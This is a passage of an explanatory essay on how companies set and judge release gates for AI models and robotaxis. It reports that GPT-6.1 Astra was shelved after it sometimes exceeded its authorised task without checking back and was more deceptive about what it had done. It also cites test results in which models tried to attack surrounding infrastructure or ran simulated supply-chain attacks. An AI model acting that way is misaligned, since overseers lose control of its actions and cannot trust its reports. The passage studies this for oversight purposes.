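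OpenAI had a written threshold for GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It later concluded that Astra met the threshold but that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI had announced the second stage before the first could produce any results, so the move to wider access depended more on a schedule than on evidence from the first stage. OpenAI was more cautious with the restricted cybersecurity tier described earlier.

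OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes exceeded its authorised task without checking back and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

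| Decision | Was the gate set in advance? | Who judged it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's larger sizes | OpenAI promised to review its approach but named no threshold for each size | OpenAI, with outside researchers studying misuse |
| Wider access to the browser agent | Anthropic wanted attack success much closer to zero but named no figure | Anthropic |
| Return of the long-horizon model | OpenAI's account mentions none | OpenAI |
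| Release of GPT-6 Astra | The capability threshold was. Whether the safeguards were sufficient was a judgement. | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI refers to a bar, but neither Rai nor Mint gives a figure for it | OpenAI |

In every row of the table, the company that wanted to expand the permitted uses also made the final decision. The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that such a company can still decide against expansion, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

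An outside judge may also choose different tests. OpenAI simulated a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. AISI used different scenarios and found the 29% rate of simulated supply-chain attacks described earlier, so both results can be right. But anyone who based the gate only on OpenAI's test would have treated the problem as solved.

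### Pressure, rare harms and the cost of waiting

Companies have strong reasons to set easy gates or reinterpret them later. Waymo is competing with Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, and a California state senator told Baron that Waymo's ambition to scale quickly was a tremendous risk. Waymo expanded its service area in August 2026, a month after returning to freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. OpenAI had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference. A written gate doesn't remove this pressure, but it makes any later loosening visible, especially if the company has already sent the gate to a regulator or outside reviewer.

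Small pilots are also bad at finding rare harms. If the office assistant leaks a file once in 500,000 emails, the pilot of 60,000 emails has only about an 11% chance of revealing the problem. At 60 million emails a year, the same rate would produce 120 leaks. Pilot users may also be unusually careful. Criminals have little reason to plant malicious web pages for an agent that only 1,000 people use, so a pilot without attacks is weak evidence about attacks after a wide release. For these harms, the owner needs testers to attack the agent deliberately, and limits on how severe the harm can be.

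Waiting can also hurt people. Suppose human drivers injure someone once per million miles, Waymo's cars cause 82% fewer injuries, as the company claims, and Waymo would replace 10 million human-driven miles a month. Each month of delay would then mean about eight extra injuries, and three months would mean about 25. A delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that. The injury rate and mileage are invented, and Waymo's average may not apply to freeways, so this estimate can't justify an early return there. It does support keeping the surface-street service running while engineers fix the freeway problem, which California allowed.

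A company can reduce the drawbacks of waiting without weakening its gate. It can test the next attribute in simulation while the current pilot runs, and give access first to the people who gain most from the product or have no good alternative. The office assistant's owner could start with employees who can't easily type, because sending by a short instruction would save them the most effort. Their results might not apply to everyone else, so the owner would still need a separate gate before opening the feature to the whole company.
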